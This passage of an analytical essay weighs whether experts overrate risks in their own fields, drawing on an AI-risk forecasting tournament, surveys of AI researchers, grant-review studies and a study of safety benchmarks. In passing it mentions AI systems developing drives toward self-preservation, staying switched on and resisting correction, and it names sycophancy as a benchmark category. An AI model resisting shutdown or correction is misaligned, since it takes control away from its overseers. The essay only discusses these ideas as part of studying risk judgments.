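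McCluskey also doubted how much the experts knew. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants and the organizers had recruited published AI researchers from leading laboratories. If his impression holds for the other participants, the tournament is better evidence of what people who study AI risk think than of what AI researchers think.

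Selection certainly affected who took part in the tournament. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and people in that movement had been reading arguments about AI risk for years. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about two other kinds of selection. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to join, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong. Both would make the gap between the two groups smaller in the tournament than it is between experts and superforecasters in general.

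Karger and colleagues suspected that motivated or at least one-sided reasoning had contributed to the stalemate. They wrote that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they had been looking for confirmation on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

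This fits what Kunda found about vague questions, since wishes can influence beliefs more when the facts are far off. It also fits an explanation that doesn't involve motivated reasoning. A person who believes that AI will become dangerous in 2060 has no reason to make extreme forecasts for 2024, and a person whose colleagues are all worried will naturally overestimate how worried everyone is.

The forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* describes another weakness in explaining the gap by motive. If AI experts had given lower estimates than the superforecasters, a critic could have blamed a motive for that too, so the experts' higher estimates are little evidence that motive explains the gap.

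### A high opinion of every risk

The nuclear experts' median for extinction by nuclear war was about 0.5 percent, and the superforecasters' was about 0.07 percent. Here, too, the specialists' figure was several times the outsiders'. Comparing specialists with superforecasters can't establish that everybody inflates their own field's risk, though the gap looks like what one would expect if they did. The table shows why with an invented example, in which an AI expert, a nuclear expert and a superforecaster rate two risks on a ten-point scale.

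| | AI, if experts are generally worried | Nuclear, if experts are generally worried | AI, if experts favour their own field | Nuclear, if experts favour their own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Nuclear expert | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Superforecaster | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In both cases, each specialist rates the risk they study four points higher than the superforecaster does. The cases differ only in how the specialists rate each other's risks. If they favour their own fields, the AI expert should be no more worried about nuclear war than the superforecaster is, and has some reason to be less worried, because the two fields compete for money and attention.

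The actual participants showed at least some of the general pattern. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people who rated one risk high tended to rate the others high too. He suggested that participants might disagree about how fragile the world is. Someone who thinks that governments usually handle emergencies badly will worry about AI, viruses and missiles, whichever one they study.

The forecasts of extinction from any cause support this a little. Experts of all kinds put the chance at 6 percent by 2100, and superforecasters put it at 1 percent. If the 6 percent is a median, like the institute's other headline figures, at least half of the experts gave 6 percent or more. The AI specialists alone were too few to make up that half, but together with the 15 generalists they could have.

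A correlation does not rule out favouritism, because an AI expert could be worried about every risk and still rate AI higher than they otherwise would. Karger also said that experts within one domain held closely correlated beliefs compared with experts in other domains, so the fields did have opinions of their own. The correlation proves least about people who work on existential risk as a whole. They would lose their subject if all such risks turned out to be tiny, and they could protect it by rating every risk high.

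The experts did not rate every risk high. In the tournament, both they and the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004 percent. Geology and astronomy provide a record of how often such events happen, so neither temperament nor a wish could affect the estimates much. Astral Codex Ten notes similar agreement on how much the climate would warm and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Whatever separates the groups seems to have an effect only when the answer is uncertain, which is true of motive, but also of attention and general pessimism.

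The insiders' higher estimates did not lead to a different priority. Hadshar reports that when participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share of each. (In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the risks.) A critic who attributes AI's priority to AI experts' interests therefore also has to explain why people without those interests chose it.

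### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI.

AI experts' forecasts of AI's abilities were too low, which is some evidence against the idea that they exaggerate whatever makes AI sound momentous. The experts also came closer than superforecasters on at least one question, the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024. They expected about $65 million, and superforecasters expected $35 million. A leak that Astral Codex Ten reported in 2023 had already put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, and Karger expected both forecasts to prove too low.

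The tournament gives only weak grounds for concluding that the experts are probably right about extinction as well. A person can correctly predict how quickly a technology will improve and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. Karger's group also compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found that they had made much the same short-range forecasts. Events up to 2025 could therefore provide little evidence for either group's view.

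Reciprocal scoring seems to favour the superforecasters, though the evidence is again thin. Hadshar reports that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction. Among AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24 percent instead of 3 percent. But the top fifth was five people, and the superforecasters scored higher because they predicted one another's forecasts well, which may just be because they had talked to each other for years.

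The Forecasting Research Institute intends to keep checking whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-term risks, a question it raises in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The forecasting questions that resolve by 2030 should help to answer it.

### Field's survey of AI researchers

In the tournament, the less worried group consisted mostly of people from outside AI. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for a similar division by surveying 111 people who work on AI, most of them outside AI safety. The respondents were mainly authors from a leading machine learning conference, and their opinions fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and believed they could always turn off a misbehaving system. People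 in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

The least worried respondents knew the fewest concepts from AI safety research. One of the concepts was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew it at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, against 41 percent of the rest. Another was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent of respondents knew that one at least fairly well. (The abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it, which was larger.)

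Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research, which would support the worried group's complaint that the others haven't read it. But the terms in his test come from a literature written largely by people who take the risk seriously. People who can define "ascendant" and "trine" are also more likely than average to believe in astrology, but that doesn't mean sceptics should study astrology before judging it. Safety researchers also did worse on some standard machine learning concepts, such as Markov random fields, which represent dependencies among uncertain quantities, and a sceptic could use that result to argue that the worried group is the one lacking knowledge.

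The link was also weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Selection might explain most of this correlation. Many safety researchers presumably chose their job because they were worried, and then learned its vocabulary. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave the statement an average of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

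A few safety researchers can create the correlation. About 9 percent of respondents were safety researchers, and the averages Field reports for them fit a group of seven or eight people. Suppose that they average 3.5 on his familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, that everyone else averages 1, and that the standard deviation of all the scores is 1.4. Suppose also that familiarity is unrelated to opinion within either group. The difference between the groups would then produce a correlation of about −0.2 by itself. The familiarity figures are guesses, but Field could easily test this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

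Most of those researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and only about a tenth of the people he emailed replied, so the two clusters may not represent the whole profession.

One experiment in the survey avoids these problems. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings and asked for their opinions before and after. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but Field could not show that any reading made a significant difference.

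This counts against the simplest version of the persuasion explanation, in which researchers are unworried only because nobody has shown them the arguments. But it leaves open how much long exposure changes people's minds. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and reading an excerpt for five minutes is very different from spending a year in a field. Overall, Field's results are easier to explain by selection than by knowledge.

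### Two kinds of climate expert

Both the tournament and Field's survey have a group that seems closer to the subject. It is much less clear who the insiders were in a survey the economist William Nordhaus published in 1994, which asked 19 experts how much damage global warming would do to the world economy. According to Nordhaus, the natural scientists among them expected 20 to 30 times as much damage as the mainstream economists did.

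Each side could have a motive for its view. Large damages would make natural scientists' warnings more important, and small damages would support the economists' view that markets can adapt to almost anything. Selection is an equally plausible explanation, since people who love forests probably become ecologists more often than economists.

But the question also required two kinds of knowledge that few people combine. Estimating the damage means working out how warming will affect crops, coasts and ecosystems, then how people will respond and what the losses are worth. An ecologist knows how badly a forest may suffer, but may not know how small a share of a rich country's income comes from forests. An economist knows that share, but may not ask what would happen to the rest of the economy if natural systems failed in ways that no past data cover. If each expert focuses on the part they understand,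 their estimates can differ widely even if nobody favours their own discipline.

This explanation could be tested by having natural scientists estimate the physical changes and economists put a price on them, then asking each group whether it accepts the other's half. If the natural scientists accepted the economists' prices but kept their original totals, despite what their own physical estimates implied, a difference in knowledge could no longer explain the gap. AI risk could be divided in much the same way. AI researchers know more than most people about whether a system is likely to resist correction, but not about how fast governments respond to emergencies. The tournament's two groups disagreed most about a question close to the second of these.

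### Data that would separate the explanations

All of these surveys measured opinions after people had chosen their fields. A university could ask new doctoral students to rate twenty research areas before they pick one, and ask again five years later. If selection explains the whole gap, the students who later join a field will already rate it higher at the start. If they begin with the same opinions as everyone else and diverge afterwards, that would rule out selection but not attention, learning or motive.

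Assigning people to topics at random would remove selection, as random roles did in the bargaining experiments. A government office or research institute could use a lottery to decide which new analysts spend six months on AI, pandemics or nuclear weapons. Each analyst would then rate all three risks. Suppose the AI analysts rate AI higher than their colleagues do. If the difference shrinks once everyone has read equally detailed accounts of all three risks, it was probably due to attention. If the AI analysts also forecast events in AI better than their colleagues do, they have learned something, and their higher rating deserves more respect.

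People who leave a field can help show whether a personal stake or knowledge explains insiders' high ratings, because they lose most of their stake but keep their knowledge. When a funder closes a programme and its researchers move to other subjects, they know as much a month later as they did before. If they suddenly rated the old subject as less important, that would suggest that having the job had raised their rating. A slow decline would fit better with fading attention or outdated knowledge. Researchers who resign are less informative, because many leave after their opinion has already fallen, and they may want to believe that they were right to go.

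## How researchers judge work in their own area

Nobody can yet check insiders' or outsiders' views of AI risk against the truth. Grant review comes closer to a real test, because scientists decide which of their colleagues' projects deserve money, and a few years later anyone can see which research other scientists found useful. Reviewers are also clearly tempted to favor their own field. In a guide for applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, a reviewer who specialized in neurotoxicology admitted to thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science."

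### Li's study of the NIH

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li quotes that reviewer and then measures how common the attitude is. She studied 93,558 R01 grant applications that NIH committees reviewed between 1992 and 2005. The R01 averages $1.7 million and supports most academic biomedical labs. Up to three committee members give each application its first scores. The committee then drops the weakest third to half, discusses the rest and votes anonymously. The NIH funds applications almost strictly in order of score until the money runs out.

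Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Coauthors and departmental colleagues have stronger ties, but NIH rules keep them out of the discussion and the vote. The rules don't exclude a reviewer who finds the applicant's research useful for their own.

The number of reviewers who cite an applicant is a poor measure of favouritism, because good scientists attract more citations and also write better applications. Li therefore used the difference between permanent committee members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who come in as needed. A permanent member typically gives first scores to eight or ten applications, against one or two for a temporary member, and has to attend the discussion of all the others. The two groups are about equally accomplished as scientists, and 35 percent of the permanent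 members at a given meeting later serve as temporary ones.

Suppose two applicants come before the same meeting, and each has been cited by exactly one reviewer. The first applicant's reviewer is permanent and the second's is temporary. Both applicants have attracted the same amount of attention, so if applicants like the first win more often, it is probably because permanent reviewers have more influence. NIH officials choose reviewers to suit the applications, so this is not quite an experiment, but Li found that the two kinds of applicant had nearly identical records and submitted work of nearly identical quality.

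In the raw data, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant was associated with a 3.3 percentage point increase in the chance of funding, which averaged 21.4 percent. Adjusting for the applicant's publications and past grants reduced this to 1.5 points. Comparing only applicants cited by the same total number of reviewers reduced it to 0.7 points, or 3.1 percent of the average chance. Most of the raw gap therefore reflected better applicants, and a critic who relied on it would have wrongly attributed that part to favouritism.

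### Separating bias from information

Even the remaining 0.7 points may not be bias. Most applications fail, so a committee that can't tell a brilliant application from a decent one may fund neither. A member who knows the area well can get the brilliant one funded without wanting to help their own area.

To separate the two explanations, Li needed to know how good each application was, including the ones the NIH had rejected. R01 applicants usually submit research that is nearly finished, and they tend to publish it whether or not they win. Li matched the words in each application's title with articles the applicant published within a year of the review, which was too soon for the grant to have paid for them. For example, she matched an application called "Traumatic Brain Injury and Marrow Stromal Cells" with an article about treating brain injury in rats with those cells. She measured quality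 by the number of citations these articles had received by 2008. Winning a grant did not seem to increase that number. Because NIH institutes have different budgets, applications with the same score sometimes won and sometimes lost, and the winners' articles were cited no more than the losers'.

Li found that reviewers both favour their own area and know more about it. Favouritism alone should make a close and influential reviewer help good and bad applications equally, whereas better knowledge should make the committee's decisions depend more on quality when such a reviewer is present. Favouritism added 0.49 percentage points to an applicant's chance per close permanent member, or 2.3 percent of the average chance. (In her conclusion, Li loosely attributes the whole 3.1 percent to bias.) An extra 100 citations raised an applicant's chance by 0.67 points without a close permanent member and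 by 1.09 points with one. Li describes these two figures as effects of one standard deviation in quality, but her arithmetic implies that they are effects of 100 citations, about a third of a standard deviation.

An applicant without a close permanent member would need about 73 more citations to make up for the favouritism. Li also writes that weak applications can suffer when reviewers know the area well. Li's figures alone imply only that strong applications gain more, since even an application that was never cited gains a little.

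In Li's model of the process, a committee may have good reason to listen to a reviewer it knows is biased. Suppose the reviewer's honest estimates of applications in his own area are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an application deserves money if it is above 70. He likes his area enough to add 10 points to each estimate, so he recommends every application he honestly puts above 60. A quarter of the applications he recommends are below 70, but the average for the whole group is 80, so the committee is right to follow his recommendations. If he adds 30 points, he recommends everything above 40, and the average falls to exactly 70. If he adds more than that, the committee does better to ignore him, however much he knows.

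At the NIH, the bias was well below that limit. Li recalculated who would have won if committees had treated applicants whose work was close to a permanent member's like everyone else, which removes both the favouritism and the extra information. About 2,500 decisions changed, and the projects that would have won produced 2 to 3 percent fewer citations and publications than the actual winners. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

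That advantage is small, and the calculation compares only two options. A committee that kept the information and removed the favouritism should do better than either, but Li told the American Economic Association, in *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), that this is a much harder problem. Her calculation also leaves out a problem she described in Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013). Researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. Their later work would then look worse, which would seem to confirm the reviewers' doubts.

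Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, because other researchers supply them. If everyone in an area overrates a topic, they will cite papers on it too often, and a reviewer who shares their enthusiasm will look well informed. Li acknowledges a version of this problem, in which scientists collect citations because they are famous. Comparing applicants who have the same number of close reviewers reduces that risk, but it can't correct an error the whole area shares.

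### Harsher reviewers

Two other studies found that reviewers gave lower scores to work closer to their own. The first has the stronger design, because its organizers could decide which reviewers read which proposals. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) took over part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. It offered prizes of $2,500 for the top 12 and a chance at $1 million in later grants.

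They recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school, about a third of whom had published on the disease. Each read 15 randomly chosen proposals and rated their likely impact from 1 to 10, which made 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, and they never met to discuss their ratings.

Evaluators who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. Boudreau and colleagues also used a finer measure of closeness, comparing each proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. Scores were about 1.1 points higher for the most distant pairs than for the closest, or 0.86 points higher after adjusting for some evaluators being harsher than others. The adjusted difference is about half a standard deviation of the scores after removing average differences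 between proposals and between evaluators.

Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, worse proposals cannot explain the close evaluators' lower scores. But Boudreau and colleagues deliberately did not measure the proposals' true quality, so the close evaluators may have been too severe or the distant ones too generous.

Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary reviewing, where reviewers know who the applicants are. They analyzed 1,450 evaluations of 725 biomedical applications by 1,044 reviewers, who had rated their own expertise on each subject. Reviewers who claimed more expertise tended to be harsher. But reviewers were not assigned at random, and people confident enough to call themselves experts may also be more confident critics. The relationship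 could also change with the seniority of the reviewer and the applicant, which Gallo and colleagues took as a hint that social ties had a subtle influence.

### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | How it measured closeness | Did reviewers know the applicant? | What it measured | Effect of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Reviewer had cited the applicant | Yes | Committee's funding decision | Slightly better chance |
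| Boudreau and colleagues | Shared subject keywords | No | Private score | Lower score |
| Gallo and colleagues | Reviewer's rating of own expertise | Yes | Individual score | Lower score |

Hiding applicants' names is not a sufficient explanation, because Gallo's reviewers knew who the applicants were and were harsh anyway. The committee's discussion is a more likely one, since a member who scores an application harshly in private might still defend it in the meeting, or explain it so well that others raise their scores. Li could not check this, because the NIH destroys the individual scores after each meeting.

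Other research gives some reason to think that the setting affects reviewers' judgments. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested social influence on 247 medical school faculty members reviewing research proposals, and concluded that differences in how easily reviewers are swayed can bias the outcome. Outside science, Ferriani, Cattani and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between status and social proximity in peer evaluations*, studied eight years of a Norwegian advertising award and found that the effect of a nominee's status and ties to the judges depended on whether the judging was public or private. Neither result shows that committee discussion made harsh NIH reviewers generous.

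Boudreau and colleagues argued that rivalry does not explain why close reviewers are harsh, even though a competitor's grant may draw money and attention away from a reviewer's own work. A reviewer who fears competition should react most strongly to the very closest proposals, but scores rose steadily with distance. Such a reviewer should also be especially hard on close proposals that are highly novel, and the data showed no significant sign of this. The second test was weak, though, because it used only 689 pairs and its margin of error was wide enough to hide an effect about as large as that of distance itself. A better reason to doubt rivalry is that the applicants had published about a tenth as many papers as the evaluators, so few of them can have posed much of a threat.

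Boudreau and colleagues preferred the explanation that experts notice more flaws. Anyone can see why a new diabetes treatment would be valuable, but it may take a specialist to see that the proposed experiment will fail. Close reviewers would then give lower scores even if they wanted their area to do well. This fits Li's finding that close reviewers are better informed, but it makes her other finding more puzzling, because reviewers who see more flaws in their own area should make its applicants less likely to win grants.

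The two studies' results may differ because they measured closeness differently. Li's close reviewers had cited the applicant, which usually means they found the applicant's work useful. Boudreau's had only shown an interest in the same subject, and two researchers can share every keyword and still think each other's methods are worthless. If that is the main difference, reviewers favour their own approach more than their own topic. Someone could test this by applying both measures to the same set of applications.

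Boudreau's experiment is also a reason not to treat distant reviewers as neutral. Proposals with the most unusual combinations of keywords received lower scores, and this did not depend noticeably on how close the evaluator's expertise was to the topic. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that those proposals were worse. But if people tend to misjudge unfamiliar ideas, outsiders will underrate a young field such as AI safety even though they have nothing to gain.

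### Authors' forecasts of their own papers

In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asked authors to estimate each of their submissions' chance of acceptance. Charvi Rastogi and her colleagues reported a median estimate of 70 percent, but the conference accepted about 25 percent of submissions.

Unreliable reviewing can't explain the difference between authors' estimates and the acceptance rate. It makes individual decisions hard to predict, but it doesn't change how many papers get in, and authors could look up the acceptance rates of earlier years. If the median estimate is 70 percent, at least half of the estimates were 70 percent or higher, so the average would have been at least 35 percent even if all the others were zero.

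Wanting to succeed may have skewed the authors' estimates, or they may have considered only their own papers and not the competition. Authors invited to review for the conference were somewhat better calibrated than the rest, as expected if seeing other submissions helps. But they were probably also more experienced, so this is weak evidence that the errors came from overlooking the competition rather than from wanting to succeed.

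Authors' judgments were more useful when they compared their own papers. Their rankings disagreed with the conference's decisions about a third of the time, and coauthors who ranked the same papers disagreed with each other about as often. An author's estimate of a 70 percent chance of acceptance is a poor guide to a paper's chances, but the author's opinion of which of two papers is better still contains some information. Similarly, a researcher's ranking of projects within a specialty could be more informative than their estimate of how important the specialty is.

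### Researcher allegiance

Preferences can also affect the evidence itself. Psychologists who compare two psychotherapies often favor one, perhaps because they trained in it or invented it. This preference is called researcher allegiance. In 1999 Lester Luborsky and his colleagues examined 29 such comparisons, measuring allegiance from the researchers' own statements, colleagues' ratings and the published papers. The combined measure correlated at 0.85 with which therapy came out ahead, so a reader could have predicted most of the results from knowing who ran the trial.

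Later work found a much weaker link. In 2013, Thomas Munder and his colleagues summarized 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of about 0.26, which corresponds to roughly 7 percent of the variation in results, compared with the earlier estimate of about 70 percent. That is still enough to matter when two therapies are similarly effective.

Sceptics objected that psychologists may prefer a therapy because it did well in earlier trials, and that if it really is better, it will tend to win again. Munder's group tested this in 2012 by looking only at comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, which seem to work about equally well. If allegiance only followed the better treatment, it should not have predicted the results. It still explained about 12 percent of the variation in results across 29 comparisons.

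This answers the general objection better than the more specific one that Munder's group judged allegiance from published reports, which researchers write after seeing their results. A team may describe its preferred treatment more warmly if the treatment did well in the trial. Judging allegiance from statements researchers made before the trial would avoid this problem. The link between allegiance and results could also arise without biased analysis, because therapists who believe in a treatment may deliver it better.

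A similar problem arises when AI researchers test their own safety methods. If they choose the comparison, tune their own method carefully and run the alternative with its default settings, their preference for their own method will affect the results that outsiders read.

### From projects to whole fields

None of these studies tested whether a field deserves its standing relative to other fields. NIH committees have themes, such as "Clinical Neuroplasticity and Neurotransmitters," and Li compared only applications reviewed at the same meeting. Her results concern which projects a committee on neuroplasticity should fund, and would be the same if the subject were much less important than the committee's members believed.

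Judging projects harshly also doesn't protect a reviewer from overrating the field. A computer scientist who specializes in formal verification could reject nine out of ten verification proposals, for excellent reasons, and still tell a foundation that verification is the best use of its money. She may even have an incentive to do both. When the budget for verification is fixed, a colleague's grant leaves less for her, but when a foundation is choosing between verification and another subject, she and her colleagues all gain if it chooses verification.

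Researchers' better information about their own area may not carry over to judgments about AI risk either. Li's close reviewers knew more about the applications, and later citations confirmed this. To estimate how much a field would reduce AI risk, a researcher also has to know what other fields could do and how a disaster might happen, and working in one field provides little of that knowledge. No one can yet check such an estimate against a later result, as Li checked the committees' decisions.

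## How AI researchers argue that their own field reduces AI risk

A reader who can't check a relevance claim against results can still break it into parts. A researcher who says that her field reduces AI risk is usually making five claims: that the risk is real, that a particular technical gap contributes to it, that her field can close that gap, that the people who build AI would use the result, and that the work removes more risk than it adds by, for instance, helping companies release dangerous systems sooner.

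### Five links

The computer scientist who recommends formal verification to a foundation might fill in the steps of the argument like this. Advanced AI could do enormous harm. It could do so by exploiting a bug in the software that confines it. Verification can prove that this software has no such bug. AI companies would install the verified software even if it ran more slowly. And better confinement would not lead them to run systems they would otherwise have left switched off.

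A researcher whose argument has five links gives each a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. A colleague from another field gives each link 0.6 and gets about 0.08. They differ by 0.2 on each link, which is an ordinary difference of opinion on questions this hard, but her final estimate is about four times his.

If she had been more generous than him about only one link, she would have got 0.10. The gap is large because she leaned the same way five times, as a person who wants a certain conclusion might. Each of her numbers is defensible on its own.

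The fifth link can widen the gap further, because work that fails there does harm. If a success counts as +1, and an outcome where the first four links hold but the fifth fails counts as −1, the verification researcher expects 0.41 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.246. Her colleague expects 0.13 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.026, so her estimate is more than nine times his.

Multiplying probabilities can also make a good argument look bad. A sceptic who splits the claim into ten steps and gives each a probability of 0.8 gets 0.11 for the whole claim, even though he doubts no single step more than the researcher who made it. A field may also have several ways of helping, so one can fail without the others failing.

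### Critch's scores

Researchers rarely put numbers on claims that their own field reduces AI risk. Andrew Critch did in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), where he scored each of ten areas of AI research out of ten and called the scores "entirely subjective." He had worked on the mathematics of decision-making and had spent two years writing a research agenda on AI and human survival.

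He separated three things that researchers easily confuse. Helpfulness is how much new results in an area would reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparably bad outcome, counting both harmful and good uses of those results. Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about that risk would learn by working in the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of the need. He scored it for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030.

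| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it makes decisions. Critch gave it 8 for educational value because he thought it did more than any other area to expose bad assumptions about AI and survival. But he gave it only 3 for helpfulness, because a deep understanding of decisions could also help advertisers control public opinion, or help somebody build a powerful system at odds with human existence. A researcher who had not separated the two scores could easily have concluded that the field would help because it had taught them a great deal.

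Research on out-of-distribution robustness tries to keep an AI system reliable when conditions differ from those in its training. Critch objected to the fifth link, though he did not doubt that the research would succeed or that companies would use it. He thought that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so research that makes systems reliable sooner mostly brings the release forward. He said much the same about alignment research, which tries to get an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. He thought faster progress there would leave governments less time to agree on treaties.

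On Critch's view, a company waits for reliability to reach a fixed level before releasing a system, so research on reliability only shortens the wait. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned this in the comments. He suggested that companies weigh several qualities together. For example, a company might release a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. Without faster progress on reliability, it would release a system that scores 5 on each. With faster progress, it might release one that scores 7 for reliability and 3 for speed, and the public would get a more reliable system.

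Critch confirmed that this was more or less his assumption. He thought reliability mattered so much in real decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. Neither man cited an actual release decision, although a few well-documented launches would have been better evidence than either model. The score of 1 depends heavily on who is right.

Christiano also thought Critch had missed the most direct argument for alignment research. Future AI systems may be very competent and try to do things that nobody wants, and developers can make that less likely if they can control what their systems try to do. Critch had described only two ways for alignment to help. It could serve as a metaphor for the larger problem of fitting AI to humanity's needs, or people could use aligned systems to govern other dangerous technology. Critch thought the second came close to taking over the world. Christiano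 replied that aligned systems might just help people negotiate agreements.

Critch's answer moved the dispute to the second link. He wrote that the largest share of his probability of disaster came from problems other than individual systems disobeying their users. He argued that giving everybody a powerful and obedient assistant could make society less stable, because people would fight over what the assistants were doing and whether it was fair. Christiano expected existing firms and governments to use such assistants too, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve those institutions. Both men thought the risk was real, but they disagreed about which gap contributes most to it. Christiano suspected that most of Critch's unusual scores came from unusual estimates of the size of the various risks.

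Critch's 8 for accountability is open to a different objection. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out that regulators already require such companies to document every step of development, and can keep a product off the market if the documentation is inadequate. Governments could demand the same of AI companies without waiting for new research. If Holtman is right, accountability matters a great deal but governments lack the political will to require it, so the case for accountability as a research field fails at the second link. Critch had argued in the post that governments find it easier to demand something once researchers have shown that it is feasible. That is sensible in general, but the documentation Holtman describes is already feasible.

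### Scoring work near one's own

Agent foundations was the area Critch knew best. He was an author of two of the nine papers he listed as good examples of it. He marked both with a conflict-of-interest note and said he would have left them out if many other people were writing such appraisals. Yet he rated the area less helpful than six of the other nine areas. That rating went against his own interest, which is a reason to take it a little more seriously.

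A reader looking for self-interest could point to the other columns. Agent foundations has the highest score of the ten areas for educational value and for neglect in every year, and a high neglect score is a reason to send more people into a field. The areas Critch rated most helpful also suited the agenda he had spent two years writing. It is unclear which work should count as close to his own.

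These scores come from one researcher, and an insider's low score may simply be correct, so they can't show whether closeness to a field raised or lowered his opinion of it. They do show that a researcher doesn't always call his own field the most useful.

The replies fit a little better with the usual suspicion that researchers overrate their own field. Critch gave preference learning (teaching machines what people want) a score of 1. Christiano defended the broader project of alignment, and Rohin Shah defended work very close to preference learning. Both had written papers that Critch listed under preference learning. Their closeness to the area could explain their higher opinion of it, but they might also know more about it or have chosen to work on it because they already thought it was valuable. Shah also wrote that he was less excited about one of the listed papers, on which he was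 first author.

One reader asked other senior researchers to publish similar appraisals. If several people from each area scored all ten areas, readers could check whether each group rates its own area higher than the other groups do. One person's scores don't allow that comparison, however candid that person is.

### Capability work under a safety label

Critch asked whether research would help if it succeeded. A safety field may also appear to succeed only because AI systems in general are improving. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this could happen. They use the term to mean presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

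They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the tests on the same scale, they calculated the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. That one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models, so they used it as each model's capability score. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

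Standard capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. Several well-known safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability than the capability tests did with one another.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 |
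| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting automated attacks on safeguards | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

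"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to general capability, so a company could improve its results on those benchmarks simply by training a larger model.

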